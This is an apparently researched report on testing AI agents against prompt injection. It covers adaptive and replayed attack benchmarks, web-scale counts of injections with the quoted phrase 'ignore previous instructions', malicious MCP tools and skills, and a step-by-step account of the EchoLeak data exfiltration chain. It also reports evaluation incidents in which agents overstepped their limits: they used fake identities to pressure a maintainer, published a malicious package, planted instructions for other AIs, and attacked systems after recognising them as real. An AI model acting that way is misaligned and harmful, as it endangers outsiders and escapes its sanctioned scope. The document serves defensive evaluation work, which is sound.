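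Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, in 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each. With extended thinking and no added safeguards, 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had independently had a 0.56% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded in about 27 scenarios. For Opus 4.8 without extended thinking, 17.44% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 38 scenarios.

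This test is less adaptive than it sounds. Gray Swan's tool had been trained on the same scenarios but against an earlier set of models, and Anthropic then used it on the new ones. If Opus 4.8 was in that earlier set, part of Opus 5's advantage may come from facing an attacker trained on another model. The ranking also depends on the test. Opus 5 did better than Claude Sonnet 5 on the saved attacks (2.0% against 5.9% after 15 attempts) but worse against Shade, which succeeded against Sonnet 5 in only 7 scenarios.

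A report of zero successful attacks also needs to state how many cases were tested. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. If one scenario in 50 were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still include no vulnerable scenarios about 7% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test covered in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), although Anthropic also found it more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

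### Repeating the rules or replaying the attacks

When the attacker adapts, a later tester can reuse the test's rules: the channel, the attacker's goal, the number of attempts, and what the attacker sees and knows. For example, *GreyZone* (2026), a benchmark for automated red-teaming services, fixes the security policy, the goal and the attacker's constraints in 46 scenarios across ten applications, and lets the attack develop as the service interacts with the application.

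A test with an automated attacker is easier to repeat than one with a crowd of people, provided that the tester records the attacker's version, underlying model and settings. The tester still needs several runs because the attacker's searches vary. The same people can't repeat a competition under the same conditions, because they remember what worked last time.

The alternative is to save the successful attacks and replay them, which fits the China Mobile draft's requirement for reproducible inputs. But saved attacks favour systems released after the attackers finished. Suppose two equally secure agents each obey an unrelated 10% of all plausible wordings. Attackers work on the older agent until they have 100 successes. On replay, the older agent may obey most of the 100, while the newer one will obey about 10.

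This selection affected the results when Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Against Opus 4.5, 2.5% succeeded. Only 44 of the attacks had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5, but at least half of those worked again. Without those 44, its rate would have been at most about 1.7%. Anthropic similarly warns that its figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro aren't comparable with those for other models, because participants had attacked Gemini 3.1 Pro when producing the saved set.

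A saved set made up mostly of attacks that beat weak models will make a strong new model look almost invulnerable. The attacks that beat Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of those that beat Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5.

Developers can also train on attacks from the competitions. Gray Swan gives each participating developer the attacks on that developer's models and on open-weight models. Training on these attacks should make later models safer, but it may improve their scores on saved attacks more than their resistance to new ones. Zou and colleagues built a benchmark from the spring 2025 attacks, and most models at the time broke their policies in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. By mid-2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting results on it because Claude models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases.

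To compare an old agent with a new one, a tester should run the same attacker against both, giving it the same budget and a fresh start each time. Replaying saved attacks is better for checking that an old weakness hasn't returned.

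## Tests and incidents on the live internet

In both fixed and adaptive tests, people or programs taking part in the test produce the attacks. The China Mobile draft excludes untraceable, non-reproducible data streams, so it leaves out much of what website owners and criminals have written for agents to read. Researchers have recently started to measure how much of this material exists and what instructions it contains.

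### Injections on public websites

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) report the largest measurement in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and found 27,860 matches. Many of these were tutorials or articles about prompt injection. Removing them left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages (about 8 per million) across 285 hosts.

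They found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. These add examples but don't help estimate how common injections are, because the researchers searched for the phrases directly. The combined set of 15,387 breaks down as follows, with some injections in more than one row:

| What the injection tries to do | Injections | Share |
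|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 57.8% |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 26.6% |
| Make an AI visitor reveal itself | 3,096 | 20.1% |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17.1% |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 9.9% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

The first row includes 157 attempts to make the system run commands, such as ones that delete files or a database. These and the 13 attempts at data theft are the only injections that aim at the kind of harm most agent benchmarks simulate, and they make up about 1% of the total.

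Whether the rest qualify as attacks depends on which outputs the benchmark counts. If a page tells AI systems not to reuse someone's biography and an agent obeys, the agent has followed an instruction from untrusted content instead of its user's request. Few people would call that a security failure. A benchmark that counted every obeyed instruction as a successful attack would penalize many agents for respecting website owners' wishes.

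The people who write real injections also differ from the attackers in most benchmarks. In WASP, the attacker could post only a comment or an issue on someone else's site. In Common Crawl, the site's own operator wrote 80.6% of the injections, while 17.6% came from contributors such as people posting job adverts, and only 1.8% came from comments and similar interactions.

About half of the 15,387 injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. An agent whose harness passes on only the page's text would never receive those injections, so two agents visiting the same page can have different exposure to attack.

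Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models that were asked to summarise the pages. The models followed the injected instructions in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text, 1.1% when they received the page's HTML code and 0.2% when they received the server's raw response. The rate for raw responses is misleadingly low because 25.8% of those runs ended in errors, mostly because the input was too long for the model. None of the models had tools, so a successful injection could change only the summary.

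The injections seem to last a long time, but the estimate depends on the method. Among the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then. This method favours long-lived injections because the sample excludes any that appeared and vanished before October 2025. When the researchers instead tracked injections in HTML elements forward in time, they found that 34% had gone by January 2026. A tester who repeated a live test after three months could therefore face noticeably different attacks.

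These counts are lower bounds because the search missed instructions in images, most instructions in other languages, and pages behind a login. It would also miss cloaking, where a site shows an injection only to visitors it identifies as AI agents.

Google's threat intelligence teams also scanned Common Crawl and published their findings in April 2026. They found pranks, attempts to influence AI search results, instructions telling agents to stay away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Most of the malicious ones looked like experiments by individual website owners. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the counts, so it's unclear how many more cases there were.

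### Malicious tools and skills

Injections in tool descriptions also seem rare. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) examined about 31,000 entries from four registries of MCP servers and found 18 servers with suspicious text in their tools' descriptions or other metadata. In at least five of these, the developer seems to have mentioned another tool without realising that this could confuse an agent.

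Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious vary widely. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites one study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 collected from public registries, or 0.16%. It also cites a March 2026 Cisco report that a single campaign had planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, roughly 20% of that registry.

Studies disagree on the number of malicious skills even when they count only those from ClawHub. *Technical Report* (2026), which studied threats in the skill ecosystem, confirmed 76 by hand in an old copy of the registry. The researchers didn't have time to review every skill their detectors flagged, and they counted skills republished under other names separately. *MalSkillBench* (2026) contains 703 malicious skills from ClawHub but warns that they reflect "a few large campaigns" and not the full range of possible attacks. Similarly, one actor was responsible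 for 54.1% of the malicious skills in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026).

The share of a registry's skills that are malicious can therefore change greatly when one attacker uploads a batch or the registry deletes one. It also isn't the same as the share of installs that are malicious. A tester who sampled skills at random from ClawHub in a month when one campaign had uploaded many malicious skills would mostly be measuring how agents respond to that campaign.

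### EchoLeak and the fixed test that could have caught it

The best-documented vulnerability of this kind in a deployed assistant is EchoLeak, which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found the problem in January 2025 and reported it privately. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft deployed a fix in May and published an advisory on 11 June.

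The attacker needed no account at the victim's firm, only an employee's email address. In general terms, the attack worked like this:

1. The attacker sends an email containing instructions disguised as ordinary business text. This is third-party input.
2. The email sits in the employee's mailbox among confidential messages and documents, so it becomes part of the knowledge base.
3. The employee asks Copilot an ordinary question, which is manual input. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material.
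4. Copilot follows the instructions and writes an answer that includes a web address with confidential data inside it.
5. The program displaying the answer automatically requests that address, which delivers the data to the attacker. The employee doesn't have to click on anything.

The last step doesn't fit the draft's input classes well, because the answer is runtime-generated but becomes input for the display program rather than the model.

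Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its type, meaning it worked on a product in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers that used it. Microsoft rated the vulnerability's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

A fixed test could have included this attack. The tester would need a mock mailbox containing the attacker's email, some invented confidential files, an employee's question, and a fake outside server that records any request. All of these inputs are controllable and reproducible, so the China Mobile draft's limit wouldn't have excluded them.

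A test that covered too little of the system could easily have missed the harm. A test of the model alone would have shown only an odd-looking address in an answer. A check of the final state of the mailbox and files would have found nothing wrong, because the attack didn't change them. The test needed to include the display program and monitor the network. An independent tester would have struggled to copy this setup exactly, since Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers.

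The tester also had to think of the attack, which is a job for an adaptive attacker. But the general idea was already familiar. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, described EchoLeak as a variant of attacks he had seen in a dozen other products. These attacks rely on a combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out.

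A related attack called ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research when a user connected it to Gmail. The outgoing request came from OpenAI's service, so the customer's browser and security software might have had no record of it. A lack of known exploitation is therefore weaker evidence that no attack occurred for vulnerabilities like this one than for those whose exploitation would leave records on the customer's systems.

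### Tests that reached real people

In the summer of 2026, tests of agents that could act on a real network endangered outsiders, even though nobody had attacked the agents. The testers were measuring how well models could carry out cyberattacks, rather than whether a stranger could hijack them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. It ran the agents in a sandbox to keep them away from its other systems. AISI deliberately allowed internet access, mainly so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

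Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. An agent also sent malicious files to real people and planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, but says only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

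The agents reached the internet through a route that was open by design, so they didn't break out of the sandbox. AISI had not told them to avoid real people, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible without going outside its scope. AISI noticed the problem when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and it stopped every run within an hour of the alert. In its technical report, quoted by Willison, AISI says it is uncertain how far the model realised it was acting against real people.

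Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included an unsanctioned action, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These counts don't allow a fair comparison of the two models because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity, and one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. One agent's output thus became another agent's input through a public website, and a fair comparison on live content has to prevent this kind of interference.

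Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that were unintentionally connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that supplied the test environment, left the connection open. The models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

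Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six of them, each involving a different model:

| Model | What the test affected |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target. The model obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A public software registry, where the model published a malicious package for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one security company to get further into its systems. |
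| An internal research model | A company's internet-facing application, which the model found after scanning about 9,000 targets. |

Opus 4.7 continued after identifying the systems as probably real. Mythos 5 considered that possibility but wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. The internal model, the newest of the three, stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic thinks this may reflect progress but warns against drawing strong conclusions because the three models faced different situations.

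Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but this is not the probability that a model with internet access attacks a real company. The review covered runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and many of those runs may never have given it a reason or a chance to leave the exercise.

### Uncontrolled inputs and uncontained outputs

Live inputs weaken comparisons between agents, while outputs that reach the internet can hurt outsiders. Benchmarks can have either problem without the other:

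| | Outputs contained | Outputs not contained |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs meant to be fixed** | AgentDojo's simulated office | Anthropic's misconfigured tests |
| **Live inputs** | An agent that can read websites but not change them | AISI's July runs |

The China Mobile draft's input rule addresses the first problem but doesn't restrict where an agent's requests may go. A tester could comply by writing every document in advance and still leave an internet connection open. The draft's ban on working exploits wouldn't solve this either, because the agents in both incidents devised their own attacks.

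One compromise is to give the agent read-only access to the internet through a gateway that allows page requests but blocks uploads, messages and form submissions. If the invoice assistant tried to make a payment, a local stand-in for the payment service would record the attempt and return a fake confirmation.

Every request to read a page also sends out the page's address, which can contain confidential data, as EchoLeak showed. Some websites change something when a visitor merely opens a link, for example by confirming a subscription. An agent that requests thousands of pages can cause trouble for the sites it visits, even if each request looks harmless.

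A stricter gateway could fetch only addresses that appeared in a public search index before the run began. The agent then couldn't leak a secret by putting it in a new address, although it could still send a little information through which pages it opens. Using invented accounts and data removes most of the remaining danger, since the agent has nothing valuable to leak. These restrictions make the test less realistic, but they limit what the agent can do much more than what it reads.

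AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber ranges. It also plans to monitor runs as they happen and to require a specific reason for granting internet access.

### Why these cases do not give a rate

To estimate how often attackers hijack an agent in normal use, one would need at least three numbers:

$$\text{hijackings} = \text{pages read} \times P(\text{injection} \mid \text{page}) \times P(\text{obey} \mid \text{injection})$$

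The web measurements give a rough value for the second term. At 8 injected pages per million and a 3.9% chance of obeying, an agent would obey one injection for about every 3 million pages it read. This estimate is not much use, because agents don't open pages at random and attackers will place text where agents are likely to find it. The 3.9% also comes from a sample in which each distinct injection appeared once, so it underweights the most common ones. In that figure, obeying a request for random numbers counts the same as leaking a password.

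Incident reports have a different weakness because they depend on who looks and who chooses to publish. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed in July that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, and the two affected organisations it managed to contact hadn't noticed anything. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two testing bodies, one of them AISI, disclosed further cases on a single day in August. The cluster of reports may reflect more capable models, more searching or both.

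The incidents also lack a controlled comparison. AISI's tests combined open internet access, disabled safeguards, very difficult tasks and some faulty prompts. To find out which of these contributed to the incidents, AISI would have to change one at a time, preferably on a simulated internet.

### The case for a separate live test

The strongest argument for testing agents on live content is that a fixed test contains only what its designers thought to include. Cloaking, in which a site shows its injection only to AI agents, makes this problem worse. An ordinary crawler will save a harmless copy of the site, and every later test based on that copy will miss the attack. A tester can look for cloaking by opening the same address with the agent and a normal browser at the same time and comparing the pages.

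Live testing can also show how often agents encounter each kind of attack, which would help benchmark designers weight their cases. Injections that testers find and save could become new fixed cases.

A sensible live test would be separate from the ranked benchmark. The agent would use invented accounts and data, with permission to read but not to write, and someone would watch the run and be able to stop it. The tester would log each page in the form the model received it and publish the number of pages read, injections encountered and injections obeyed. The tester would not publish a score, because one agent might meet three injections and another none, and a ranking would then mostly measure luck.

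Telling the agent that the internet is real would also help. Anthropic's models were told the opposite, and Anthropic thinks a prompt clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept them off the internet altogether.

The main argument against such a test is that it would find very little for the effort. At the rate measured in Common Crawl, an agent would have to read about 124,000 random pages to encounter one injected page, and that page would probably contain a nonsensical request. Attempts at data theft appeared on only 10 pages in the dataset, so finding one at random would take at least 120 million pages. The tester could send the agent to pages already known to contain injections, but saving those pages and running the test offline would be simpler.

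Safety measures can fail too. Anthropic believed its tests were offline, and AISI's monitoring caught the problem only after an agent had contacted real people. Blocking enough actions to make a test safe will also stop some attacks before they cause the harm the test was meant to reveal. Keeping the results out of an official ranking won't prevent a company from advertising them as a ranking.

A small live test still seems worthwhile, mainly as a source of new cases, for developers and public institutes that can contain it properly. An organisation that only wants to rate products could start more cheaply by running a crawler that presents itself to websites as an AI agent. The crawler could find some cloaked injections and save them for the fixed benchmark, without giving any agent the chance to act on them.
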